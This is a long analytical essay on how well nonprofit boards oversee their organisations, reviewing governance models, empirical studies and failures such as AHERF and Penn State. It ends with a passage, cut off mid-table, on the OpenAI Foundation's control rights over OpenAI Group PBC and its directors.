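Many advisers blame ignorance instead. Chait, Ryan and Taylor spoke to 28 consultants about their recent work with troubled boards, and 19 said the directors did not know their roles or were confused about them. The usual remedy is to teach directors a standard list of duties: set the mission and strategy, hold management to account, choose and if necessary replace the executive director, look after the money and property, and build support in the community. The three think this fails because the list gives directors no compelling purpose.

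They compare a director with a substitute teacher. The law mostly requires directors to prevent trouble, as a school may require a substitute only to keep order. But a substitute who taught the lesson would probably have a quieter class too. In the same way, they argue, a board that expects to improve its charity will also hold it to account better than one that expects only to hold it to account.

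A board also provides much of its value without any effort from its members. Distinguished names on the letterhead reassure donors, and upcoming meetings force the staff to write a coherent account of their work. An executive director who thinks the board might ask questions stays alert even if it rarely does. If something goes wrong, there is a body that can be held legally responsible. Nonprofit Quarterly's essay likens this to a modern monarchy, which serves most of its purpose whoever the monarch is. A director who notices that the charity gets these benefits whether or not she reads the board papers has one more reason not to read them.

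The work that does need a board member comes irregularly. A board may have to hire an executive director, consider a merger or handle a scandal, and may then have nothing urgent to decide for two years. But it still meets every other month, so the staff present routine matters as strategy to fill the agenda. Chait, Ryan and Taylor asked directors to name the most serious consequence if their board did nothing for two years. The directors mentioned lost fundraising, lost advice and lost contacts, none of which is oversight.

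Boards once filled the quiet periods by helping to run the organisation. Professional managers have taken over that work and now tend to call it meddling when a director does it. Chait and his co-authors conclude that managers have "kicked the boards upstairs" to policy and strategy, where directors have little first-hand knowledge to guide their judgement.

### The job or the people?

Disengaged directors could be a cause of dull agendas as well as a result of them, because an executive director whose board never reads the papers has good reason to plan an easy meeting.

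Some evidence does point to the directors themselves, such as Ostrower's finding that boards which looked for directors with time to give were more active. Nobbie's 2001 doctoral dissertation, *Testing the Implementation, Board Performance and Organizational Effectiveness of the Policy Governance Model*, describes a survey by Brudney and Murray of chief executives at 851 Canadian nonprofits. About 72% said their board had deliberately tried to change in the previous three years. Problems with the board's composition, such as absenteeism and members who contributed too little, were especially hard to resolve.

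If a better job would make the same people more engaged, those problems should have been among the easier ones to fix. Chait could reply that a pointless job causes absenteeism, and that the executives were blaming the members for a problem the job caused. The survey doesn't show which reading is right, because the boards had tried many kinds of change and probably few had tried his.

Hermalin (2002), in *Boards of Trustees in Higher Education*, notes that many criticisms of nonprofit boards, including those by Chait and Taylor, echo complaints about company boards going back to Adam Smith in 1776. Company directors can watch profits, and many of them are paid, so weak oversight cannot come only from something specific to nonprofits. This suggests that a clearer purpose might help less than Chait and his co-authors hope. The job could still be badly designed, since company boards also have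 decisive work only irregularly, and a company also gets some benefit from merely having a board.

### One loan, three kinds of question

Their alternative divides governing into three modes. In the fiduciary mode, a board looks after the organisation's assets and makes sure it obeys the law, stays faithful to its mission and answers for its performance. In the strategic mode, the board works with management to set priorities and decide where the money goes. In the generative mode, the board and the executives decide what a confusing situation means and which problem they need to solve, which shapes the strategy that follows.

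Chait and colleagues illustrate the modes with the decision by the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston to lend 21 Monets to the Bellagio casino in Las Vegas. Trustees in the fiduciary mode would ask whether the paintings could travel safely, who would insure them, whether any bequest restricted where they could go, and how much the casino would pay. In the strategic mode they would ask whether fewer people would visit the museum while the Monets were away, how a link with Las Vegas would affect its reputation, and how it could use the income. In the generative mode they would ask whether the museum should lend to the highest bidder, whether it should show art where crowds already gather, and how conservative an institution it wanted to be.

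A board's answers to the generative questions can change how much all its other answers matter. Suppose the paintings can travel, the insurance is sound and no bequest forbids the loan. A board that asks only fiduciary questions will approve it. But if the trustees decide that masterpieces should not go to whoever pays most, the insurance no longer matters. If they decide that the museum exists to reach people who would never enter it, a casino may be a better place for the Monets than another museum, and they might accept a lower fee.

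According to *In Trust*'s 2005 review of *Governance as Leadership*, boards that do only fiduciary work can become rigid, miss outside threats and bore their members, and those that do only strategic work can drift into wishful planning.

The generative mode matters for oversight because an executive director who defines a problem alone steers what the directors discuss. If the tutoring charity's scores are flat and she blames poor attendance, a board that helped define the problem could ask why she ruled out the teaching method. Whether the OpenAI Foundation is mainly a grant-maker or mainly the overseer of a company is also a generative question, because the answer affects what its directors look at.

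Chait and colleagues want directors to do this work by leaving the boardroom to learn from the people around the organisation, arguing more freely than formal rules of debate allow, and looking for patterns in past decisions. *Good Remedy* (2008), a review of the book in The Philanthropist, describes how directors of the Family Service Association of Toronto went in small groups in November 2006 to meet people using its programmes. One director called this her most meaningful opportunity in six years on the board to see the value of the work. Her remark supports the complaint about how boards use their members. Such visits also give directors information that has not passed through the executive director, although staff probably still choose which programmes the directors see.

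### Interviews, a questionnaire and a trial

Chait's research began with colleges. In 1991 Chait, Holland and Taylor reported on interviews with trustees of 22 higher education institutions. They divided a board's performance into six areas: contextual, educational, interpersonal, analytical, political and strategic. According to Nobbie, they found a "positive and systematic association" between board performance and the institutions' finances. This could equally mean that good boards make colleges richer or that rich colleges attract better trustees.

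Holland and others turned the six areas into the Board Self-Assessment Questionnaire, in which directors answer 65 items about their own board. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Nonprofit Boards*, Jackson and Holland (1998) tested it on 623 directors of 34 nonprofits and judged it a sound tool. They also compared the scores with the organisations' finances. Nobbie reports a correlation of 0.34 between a board's overall score and its organisation's financial reserves, so the scores account for about 12% of the variation in reserves.

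The estimate is also very imprecise, because it comes from only 34 organisations. If Jackson and Holland calculated it from one score per board, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6, so the true correlation could be negligible or strong. Taken separately, five of the six areas had a positive but not statistically significant correlation with reserves. The sixth, the educational area, covers how well a board keeps its members informed, and it was not positively correlated with reserves.

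Gill, Flynn and Reissing (2005), in *The Governance Self-Assessment Checklist*, compared the available questionnaires before designing their own. As far as they knew, only Jackson and Holland's had data linking it to an organisation's effectiveness, but they found its six areas "somewhat abstract". They tested their own, more concrete list of 144 statements on 281 directors and 31 executive directors from 32 organisations, and asked outsiders, such as funders, to rate how effective 27 of those organisations were. This is better than letting boards judge themselves, but the organisations had volunteered for the study and suggested the outsiders.

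The most direct evidence that boards can improve comes from a three-year trial by Holland and Jackson (1998), which Nobbie also describes. The researchers coached, taught and advised the directors, chairs and chief executives of ten nonprofit boards as part of a development programme. A matched group of 14 boards received no help. Directors filled in the Board Self-Assessment Questionnaire before and after. Scores rose significantly on the coached boards, and rose most in the areas those boards had chosen to work on. The type of organisation made no difference.

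Measuring a comparison group before and after is better than running a single survey. But groups matched on traits like size or field may still differ in their willingness to change, and a board that agrees to lengthy coaching is probably more willing than most. The questionnaire is a bigger weakness, because the coaches wrote it and directors who had spent months learning what a good board does would know which answers described one. Even if they had learned only the vocabulary, their scores would have risen most in the areas they had worked on.

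The largest gain came in the educational area, the one with no positive link to reserves in Jackson and Holland's data. Gains there can still help, because a board needs information to oversee anything. But the trial did not measure whether the coached boards questioned more proposals or caught more mistakes.

The result is awkward both for those who blame the design of the job and for those who blame the directors. The same directors reported working better after receiving help, so replacing them was not necessary. But the help was mostly the kind of training that Chait, Ryan and Taylor later said could not solve the problem.

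### Carver's opposite remedy

John Carver, a psychologist who had managed public health services, made a similar complaint about boards but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Boards That Make a Difference* (1990) he wrote that they spend too much time on trivial items, react to staff proposals instead of leading, and go over work the staff have already done. He proposed a strict written division of labour, which he calls Policy Governance.

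The board writes four kinds of policy. Its "ends" policies state what results the organisation should achieve, for whom and at what cost. Its "executive limitations" state what the chief executive may not do. The other two kinds cover how the board delegates authority and judges performance, and how the board itself works. The chief executive may choose any method the limitations do not rule out, and the board checks her results and conduct against these policies.

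At the tutoring charity, the ends policy might be that 300 children who are behind in reading catch up within two years, for no more than $1,500 each. The limitations might forbid the executive director to let reserves fall below three months' spending. She could then choose the textbooks and the vending machines without asking anyone.

Carver's method helps oversight because the board decides what success means before the results come in. If the scores stay flat, the executive director cannot easily claim that the real aim was confidence all along. Chait's generative board might invite that discussion, and sometimes it should, because the original aim may have been wrong. Chait's approach therefore protects a board better against choosing the wrong goals, but less well against shifting them later.

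Written limits work only for dangers that directors have foreseen. A school board member who answered Nobbie's survey complained that the chief executive had "taken advantage of us not thinking of every limitation" and made major decisions without telling the board. The Toronto agency had also adopted a version of Carver's model, and its policies said that the executive director needed no annual review because his performance was the same as the organisation's. When Yves Savoie became executive director in 2003, he and the board agreed to introduce one. Savoie later helped write The Philanthropist's review, which adds that Carver's separation of roles sometimes concentrated power in the chief executive and cut directors off from the organisation's work.

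Carver claims that his model suits any governing board. Nobbie tested the model by comparing 32 American and Canadian organisations that used it with two other groups. The first was the 309 American nonprofits that replied out of a random sample of 1,500. The second was 26 organisations that had received training or assessment from the National Center for Nonprofit Boards, now called BoardSource.

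Chief executives of organisations using Carver's model reported more improvement in meeting goals over the previous five years, and more satisfaction with their jobs, than those in the random sample. Their organisations did not do significantly better than the random sample on finances, obtaining resources or internal processes. They did not do significantly better on any measure than the 26 organisations that had worked with the National Center.

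Both favourable results depend on chief executives' opinions. A chief executive whose board has promised in writing to leave her methods alone may well enjoy her job more, whether or not the board oversees her properly. Nobbie also warns that boards which had invested time and money in the model, and had volunteered for the study, might overstate its benefits. However, the study could easily have missed real differences between the two kinds of training. With groups of 32 and 26, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The results fit the idea that any serious effort to improve a board helps a little, and give no good reason to prefer Carver's model.

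### What a board may neglect while it reflects

Chait's later work has been tested even less than Carver's. The Philanthropist's reviewers, who admire the book, say it draws heavily on its authors' experience as consultants and describe its advice as "remedies without dosage". The book recommends recruiting directors for their intellectual, reputational, political and social "capital" but does not explain how to assess these.

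They also think it suits organisations where the board and management trust each other and have no serious conflict, and they advise against using it as a blueprint in a crisis. This severely limits its use for oversight. A board may trust an executive director who manages its information as skilfully as Maitlis's orchestra executives did, and long discussions with her about the meaning of the organisation's work would not reveal that she was doing so.

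Generative work, like fundraising, could also take the place of checking. An executive director with disappointing reading scores might be glad to spend a board meeting on what it means to be a good reader. At St. Clare's Hospital, whose pension plan collapsed, the directors needed to notice that the hospital had not paid its contributions, not to find a new way to frame the problem. Chait and colleagues do call the fiduciary mode the "bedrock" of governance. But they also say that the generative mode is the bigger and potentially more rewarding challenge, and directors with little time may take in only that part.

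The danger would be smaller if more interesting work made directors check more, as the comparison with the substitute teacher predicts. This is hard to test because generative work is hard to measure. A researcher can find out whether a board reviewed the accounts, but to judge whether it framed a problem well, she would have to know how management would have framed it alone and wait to see whether the board's version was better. Asking people for their opinion would not solve this, since Herman and Renz, whose work Nobbie summarises, found a correlation of only 0.06 between what staff and directors thought of their organisation's effectiveness.

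Researchers have found more evidence for the benefits of the strategic mode. Bradshaw, Murray and Wolpin (1992) surveyed 417 Canadian nonprofits and found that strategic planning had the strongest link to perceived board effectiveness, although boards' links to objective measures of organisational performance were modest. Siciliano (1997) found that among 240 YMCAs, those with a formal planning process had stronger finances and higher ratings for their social work. *The internal organizational performance influence factors study* (2024) cites Zhu's Canadian survey of 217 companies and 156 nonprofits to support the claim that boards active in strategic decisions can improve performance. But successful organisations may also have more time to plan, and none of these studies isolates the generative mode.

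Advisers still recommend it despite the lack of tests. BoardSource's *Using Generative Governance Principles for Better Boardroom Conversations* presents the three modes as a foundation for governance, with each building on the one before. *Governance as Leadership*, an interview with Ryan published by the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, describes the generative mode as the one in which boards can add unique value. Bridgespan's *From Functional to Extraordinary* (Menezes, Fisher and Porteous, 2025) still lists generative thinking among the habits of extraordinary boards.

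A fair trial of generative discussions would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit sixty boards that want help, choose thirty at random to start the discussions now, and ask the others to wait two years. Outsiders who did not know which boards had started could then read the minutes and board papers and count how often each board asked for information that management had not offered, and how often the answer changed a decision.

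## Whether weak oversight does harm, and whether size or pay cures it

Counting how often directors' questions change decisions would show whether coaching makes a board more inquisitive, but not whether charities with inquisitive boards do better. Researchers have looked for a benefit by studying thefts, donations, reputations and, at hospitals, patient deaths. Most of the links they find are in the direction reformers hope for, but few of the studies can rule out that successful organisations simply tend to have such boards.

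### Stolen money

Since 2008, larger American charities have had to state on their tax return whether they discovered a significant diversion of assets during the year, meaning theft or other unauthorised use exceeding $250,000, 5% of the charity's yearly receipts or 5% of its assets. The same return asks about audits, committees and written policies. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) used both sets of answers in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, pairing each of 764 reports of diversions from 2008 to 2012 with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported none. The average loss was $1.5 million among the 319 reports that gave an amount.

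They then tested eleven governance measures together, controlling for each charity's age, growth, size, complexity and share of spending on programmes. The last column of the table gives the results for eight of these measures.

| Measure | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Fewer diversions after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | No clear link |
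| Board receives the tax return before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No clear link |
| Average share of independent directors | 81% | 84% | No clear link |
| Municipal bond debt | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes |

Harris and colleagues write that an audit is associated with about a 35% lower likelihood of a diversion, and that bond debt and government grants are each associated with a 38% lower likelihood. These figures are regression coefficients (−0.350, −0.379 and −0.377) misread as percentages. The right conversion depends on the model, which the article describes as a probit in one place and a logistic regression in another. In a logistic regression, the audit coefficient of −0.350 means 30% lower odds of a diversion. In a probit, it means about 43% lower odds for a charity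 that would otherwise have an even chance of being in the diversion group. If one unaudited charity in 100 has a diversion, the figure for similar audited charities would be about 0.7 in 100 using the logistic conversion and 0.6 using the probit conversion, a worthwhile reduction in either case.

The result for government grants is much shakier. Charities with a diversion were more likely to have such grants, and the link reverses only after adjustment for complexity, which Harris and colleagues measured by counting a charity's sources of income. Government grants are one of the three sources they counted, so a charity's first grant lowers its score in the model by 0.377 but also adds a source, which raises the score by 0.791. The charity is then more likely to report a diversion than before. The 38% compares charities with the same number of sources, such as one funded by gifts and grants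 and another funded by gifts and fees, so it is no reason to think that taking government money protects a charity from theft.

The measures closest to what directors do themselves had the weakest links. The coefficient for giving the board the tax return before filing was about half as large as the one for an audit, and the form records only whether directors received the return, not whether they read it. Audit committees showed no clear link once the model included audits, but the two are so highly correlated (0.72) that their links are hard to separate.

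Harris and colleagues do not claim that any of these practices prevents theft. Careful managers may both hire an auditor and watch spending closely, and bond investors prefer charities whose books are already in order, so the practices may look more effective than they are. Undiscovered theft probably has the opposite effect, because a charity counts as having a diversion only if somebody notices and reports it. A charity whose board never looks may be counted as clean, so the true link between audits and theft could be stronger than the measured one.

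Theft is also a narrow kind of harm. The tutoring charity could account for every dollar and still not teach anyone to read.

### Which came first

Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) also examined whether weak governance reduces charities' income. *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* covers 10,846 organisations from 2008 to 2010 and groups their answers about governance into seven dimensions. Donations and government grants were positively associated with six of the seven, including written policies, audits, board oversight and the board's approval of executive pay.

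If donors are responding to governance, a weak board costs its charity money. But a larger income can also lead to better governance. A charity with a large income can afford an auditor and a lawyer to write its policies, and government grants often require an audit, as Ostrower points out. In that case the grant leads to the audit, which is reverse causation. Donors also cannot observe what happens in board meetings, so at best they reward charities that report good governance.

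In *Board practices of especially effective and less effective local nonprofit organizations* (2000), Robert Herman and David Renz of the University of Missouri–Kansas City judged charities' effectiveness by their reputation among people who knew them. The charities judged most effective had boards that a separate set of judges also rated more effective. Those boards used more of the practices that guides recommend, and Herman and Renz concluded that it made sense to spread these practices.

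Herman and Renz's own follow-up weakened that conclusion. *Nonprofit Organizational Effectiveness*, based on a 2002 conference talk, reports data on 64 welfare, health and disability charities in one metropolitan area in 1993–94, and on 44 of the same charities in 1999–2000. The correlation between ratings of the board and ratings of the organisation was 0.64 in the first round (59 organisations) and 0.40 in the second (31 organisations). The fall could easily be chance, because with 31 organisations the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.66.

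Following the same charities over time allowed a better test. If the recommended practices make boards more effective, boards that adopted more of them should have risen in their ratings. Of the 44 charities, 24 had increased their use of the practices and 14 had reduced it. *Doing things right* (Herman and Renz, 2004) found that these changes did not predict a board's rated effectiveness in the second round, after controlling for its rating in the first. The earlier pattern may therefore have come from capable boards adopting the recommended practices. But the test could have missed a modest correlation, because many of the analyses covered only about 35 organisations, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.45.

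A larger sample would not fix the ratings, because directors and chief executives judged a board partly by the charity's finances, and funders judged it partly by its members' prestige. If the tutoring charity received a large bequest, its board would probably get a higher rating, even if the directors had done nothing to earn it.

The clearest evidence comes from a law imposed on charities, New York's Nonprofit Revitalization Act, which reduced chief executives' ability to influence their own pay. *Regulating CEO Pay* (Babenko, Bennett and Sen, 2021) used data on 14,765 nonprofits from 2009 to 2017 and found that the act lowered chief executives' pay by 2–3%. The executives did not work less hard, and the nonprofits later attracted larger donations, more volunteers and more revenue.

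Because a legislature forced boards to change, this design comes close to the test missing from research on executive directors who vote on their boards. The mechanism is still somewhat uncertain, since the act also tightened rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, and donors may have given more because the law reassured them. The gains are also in money and volunteers, which support a charity's work but do not measure how well it does that work.

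### More rules at larger charities

Most of the evidence so far comes from small and middle-sized charities, and some of the weak oversight it shows occurs because the organisations are too small to afford better. In Ostrower's survey, the boards of larger charities oversaw finances more actively and did more to evaluate the chief executive.

Written rules become more common with size much faster than that. Among charities that had bought goods or services from their own directors, 30% of those spending under $100,000 a year had a written conflict-of-interest policy, compared with 97% of those spending over $40 million. Between the same two groups, the share that required directors to disclose their financial interests rose from 18% to 96%, but the share in which other directors approved the purchases beforehand fell from 90% to 66%.

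Part of that fall has an innocent explanation. A university buys from thousands of suppliers, and its staff may clear a routine purchase from a trustee's company under a policy the board approved years ago. At a small charity, everyone on the board knows that the treasurer's firm prints the leaflets. But the purpose of the policy is to have disinterested people review such deals.

As a charity grows, its directors also have more to oversee but not much more time to do it. Judging by the board sizes in the Stanford survey, a charity that grows from $1 million to $100 million might add half a dozen directors. Unless each director works far longer, the board depends more on committees, staff and summaries.

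### Hospital boards and the quality of care

Hospitals offer a better test than most charities, because many are large nonprofits and outsiders measure their results. In *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed the chairs of nonprofit hospital boards. The trade publication HealthLeaders reports that they started with 3,410 hospitals' scores for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They drew 1,000 hospitals at random, with extra hospitals from the top and bottom tenths, and 722 chairs replied.

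Fewer than half of the chairs put quality of care among their board's top two priorities, and few reported any dedicated training in it. Only 44% said quality was one of the top two criteria for evaluating the chief executive (O'Reilly, 2009). Most of these boards judged the chief executive mainly on other things, even though their hospitals existed to treat patients and had professional managers, auditors and lawyers.

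Boards of high-performing and low-performing hospitals behaved very differently. Jha told HealthLeaders that boards at the best hospitals ask questions like "how many patients did we harm last month?" Such questions may make a hospital safer. But a chief executive will also enjoy presenting excellent infection rates, so good care may lead boards to discuss care more.

Jha and others later surveyed the chairs of English hospitals, and 132 of 171 replied. The English chairs knew more about quality than the American ones and spent a greater share of their time on it, but the link between board engagement and hospital performance was generally weaker in England. In both countries, chairs greatly overestimated how good their hospitals' care was. A chair who thinks a poor hospital is a good one has no reason to press its managers, and will answer a survey about the board's oversight in good faith.

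*Hospital Board And Management Practices Are Strongly Related To Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) used surveys of American and English hospitals to examine the managers who stand between the board and the patient. Hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, against 2.70 for the rest, according to a summary by Relias Media, which publishes for health professionals. A board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score 0.297 standard deviations higher. A hospital whose board was better than five in six others would therefore typically have better management than about 62% of hospitals, a real difference but a smaller one than "strongly related" suggests. Hospitals with better boards and managers also gave better care, but HealthLeaders noted that nobody yet knew exactly how boards affect it.

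Some specific practices are also associated with fewer deaths. A systematic review, *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, summarises a 2009 survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues, which used a combined measure of deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The measure was 6.2 where the board had a quality committee and 7.9 where it had none. It was 6.5 where quality was a regular item at board meetings and 8.6 where it was not. It was 6.6 where the evaluation of senior executives was tied to quality and safety and 7.6 where it was not.

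Deaths were slightly higher at hospitals that reported corrective action after medical errors to the board (7.0, against 6.6 at those that did not), but the difference was not significant. Reverse causation could explain this too, because a hospital where more goes wrong has more corrective action to report. If so, the study understates the value of reports that follow a problem and overstates the value of committees that well-run hospitals tend to set up anyway.

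*Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, describes the link between board engagement and quality in the wider literature as generally small but significant. The same seems true of large nonprofits in general. Better oversight probably helps somewhat, but a nonprofit's size does not ensure that its board provides it.

Hospitals also show the limits of the outside checks that were associated with less theft. Serious failures of care at Mid Staffordshire, an English public hospital trust, led to a public inquiry. *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* describes a later concern that boards had relied on external audit and verification and paid too little attention to patient care. Directors can stop asking questions once an inspector approves, much as they may stop reading the accounts when they have a diligent treasurer.

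### Two failures under eminent trustees

The Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation grew from a Pittsburgh hospital into one of Pennsylvania's largest health systems, mostly by buying medical schools, hospitals and doctors' practices in the Philadelphia area. In July 1998 it filed for bankruptcy with debts of about $1.3 billion, at the time the largest failure of a nonprofit health care organisation in the country. Leading business executives from Pittsburgh sat on its board.

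In *The Fall of the House of AHERF* (2000), Burns and colleagues describe a parent board and a network of about ten other boards, together responsible for 55 corporations. Few people sat on more than one board, so each board did not know what the others were doing. Managers were able to move large amounts of cash from strong hospitals to weak ones. They also covered running costs with money that donors had given for other purposes, and the accounts made the system look healthier than it was.

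No trustee could have seen all this from the papers for one board. But the trustees knew about the purchases because they had approved them. Even without training in accounting, they could have asked how much each new hospital was losing and which of the others was paying for it. Burns and colleagues fault management for buying hospitals and practices without examining them properly, and a board that had asked to see the examinations would have discovered this.

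Allegheny also had the outside checks that looked most useful against theft. Coopers & Lybrand, now part of PwC, audited its accounts, and rating agencies assessed its bonds. Burns and colleagues conclude that both also failed to protect the system. Trustees who saw that the auditors and agencies were satisfied had some excuse for their own lack of concern.

Pennsylvania State University's trustees lacked a different kind of information. In June 2012 a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, of sexually abusing ten boys. The trustees had hired Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to find out how the university had handled earlier warnings, and his firm published its *Report of the Special Investigative Counsel* that July.

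The university had received two main warnings. In 1998 its police investigated a mother's complaint that Sandusky had showered with her son. In 2001 a graduate assistant reported seeing him in a shower with a boy. Freeh found that the president, Graham Spanier, did not tell the trustees about either, and that the board had no regular procedure for learning about major risks. Some trustees told his investigators they felt they were "rubber stamping" decisions that Spanier and a smaller group of trustees had already made.

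The board had a third chance in March 2011, when a newspaper reported that a grand jury was investigating Sandusky. In May, Spanier and the university's lawyer briefed the trustees. According to Freeh, the briefing played the matter down, and the trustees neither pressed for details nor asked for further reports. When prosecutors brought charges in November, the board had no plan. Spanier and the family of the head coach, Joe Paterno, rejected Freeh's conclusion that the university's leaders had concealed the abuse. That dispute is about what the leaders knew and intended, so it doesn't affect the finding that the trustees did not follow up between May and November.

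The trustees included experienced executives. In 2011 the board's vice chair was the chief executive of US Steel, and another trustee was the chief executive of the drug company Merck. Alumni elected nine of the 32 trustees, and boards with elected directors were generally more active in Ostrower's survey. Yet at both institutions, although the board met, had committees and approved large decisions, the executives decided what the board heard about the most dangerous subject.

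These two disasters show that a large organisation with distinguished trustees can have the same weaknesses as a small one. Two cases cannot show how often large nonprofits fail in this way, especially cases that are famous because they ended so badly.

### Paid directors have similar complaints

Companies pay their directors, but few nonprofits do. Even among charities that spend over $40 million, only 10% pay. Those that pay have better board attendance but no more active oversight.

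PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covers about 600 directors of American public companies, 55% of whom thought at least one colleague on their board should be replaced. Of that 55%, 39% (about one in five of all the directors) gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% in 2025. Only 36% of those who wanted someone replaced said their board considers skill gaps when it plans for new members.

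In PwC's survey of directors, 81% rated fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important when choosing a new director, while only 27% said the same of specialised expertise. Nonprofit boards whose members recruit their friends appear to make a similar choice, and they tend to be less active. In the PwC survey, 81% of directors also said their board could challenge management on strategy more effectively.

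The gap between the ratings for fit and expertise is probably not strong evidence against boards. The survey's examples of specialised expertise were cybersecurity, AI and sustainability, and a board may sensibly prefer someone with good general business judgment to a specialist in one of these. "Fit" can mean a willingness to prepare and listen as well as a reluctance to disagree. The survey also let directors rate both as very important, so the figures do not show that they would reject an expert in favour of a congenial colleague.

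PwC also has an interest in finding that boards lack skills and need better processes, because it sells consulting to companies. The figures are self-reported, and nearly anyone would agree that their board could challenge management more effectively. But self-report bias usually makes answers more favorable, so it probably doesn't explain the 55% who want to replace a colleague. BoardSource's nonprofit surveys have the same two weaknesses, so it would be inconsistent to accept one organization's surveys and dismiss the other's.

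PwC's results suggest that weak oversight is not specific to nonprofits. *What Can For-Profit and Nonprofit Boards Learn from Each Other?*, by Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan, reports weaknesses in both kinds of board from other surveys. About 78% of nonprofits and about half of companies could not immediately name a successor if their chief executive left. About 90% of company directors thought nonfinancial factors were critical to success, but half or fewer rated the information they received about those factors as good or excellent. The tutoring charity's directors have a similar problem, because they see pupil numbers but no reading scores.

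Nonprofits are ahead of companies in the formal independence of their board chairs. Donatiello and colleagues report that the chief executive also chairs the board at only 3% of nonprofits, whereas only a quarter of companies have a fully independent chair. If formal independence were enough to produce good oversight, nonprofit boards should be clearly better at it than company boards.

None of this isolates the effect of pay, because companies differ from charities in many other ways. Pay may attract people with the time and skill to oversee, and it gives them a reason not to neglect the work. But it also gives them a reason not to annoy the colleagues who decide whether to renominate them. The well-paid directors in this comparison still report that their boards have limited expertise, challenge management weakly and get poor information about anything except finances.

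Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ more clearly in what happens after a board has failed. In *Control Without Ownership*, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios find that nonprofit hospitals with poor financial performance are half as likely as for-profits to be acquired. A nonprofit hospital's nonfinancial performance doesn't affect whether another hospital acquires it, so if its care is bad but its finances are sound, patients have to rely on the board to improve it.

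## How the OpenAI Foundation's board is set up and what it has done

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company that makes ChatGPT, and the public relies on the Foundation's board much as patients rely on a hospital's board. The rules for this control are detailed and mostly public, but OpenAI has disclosed much less about how the directors use it.

### The shares that give control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. On 28 October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees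 and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Their terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with the nonprofit dated the day before the restructuring. As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, its board can remove the company's directors and is the only body that can appoint them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates critical of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that the right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else might therefore be able to dismiss a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

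The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets, among other things. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. These terms may soon matter more, because OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

By September 2026 the Foundation's stake in the company it controls was worth close to $200 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would therefore cost it about $20 billion, twenty times what it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. Even a director with no money of her own in OpenAI could reason that faster growth would pay for more medical research.

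### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring because they supervise charitable assets, and neither objected after OpenAI made certain commitments. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists among them a right to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California's memorandum also requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

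Its most unusual condition is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security matters. On most other matters they can weigh investors' returns against the mission. The condition would stop a director from arguing that the company should release a risky model because a delay would hurt the share price, or because a lower price would leave the Foundation less to give away.

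The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. A decision about whether to release a model that failed a safety test clearly falls under the rule. A decision about hiring more engineers to monitor models during training could be a safety decision or a budget decision, and the directors may weigh profits only if it is a budget decision.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety. On paper, these powers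 go well beyond those of most nonprofit committees.

The company must also give the Foundation the staff, research access and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

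Other conditions leave more to the company. A majority of its directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must have yearly training on their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. The company's deputy general counsel signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. None of this is improper, but it means the company's employees represent the charity that is supposed to oversee them and help teach its directors their duties.

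### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation had eight directors when it restructured. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run large financial companies, and in September it added Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives the backgrounds of most of the other directors.

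| Director | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI start-up | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Voting member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voting member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Voting member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Voting member |
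| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Voting member |
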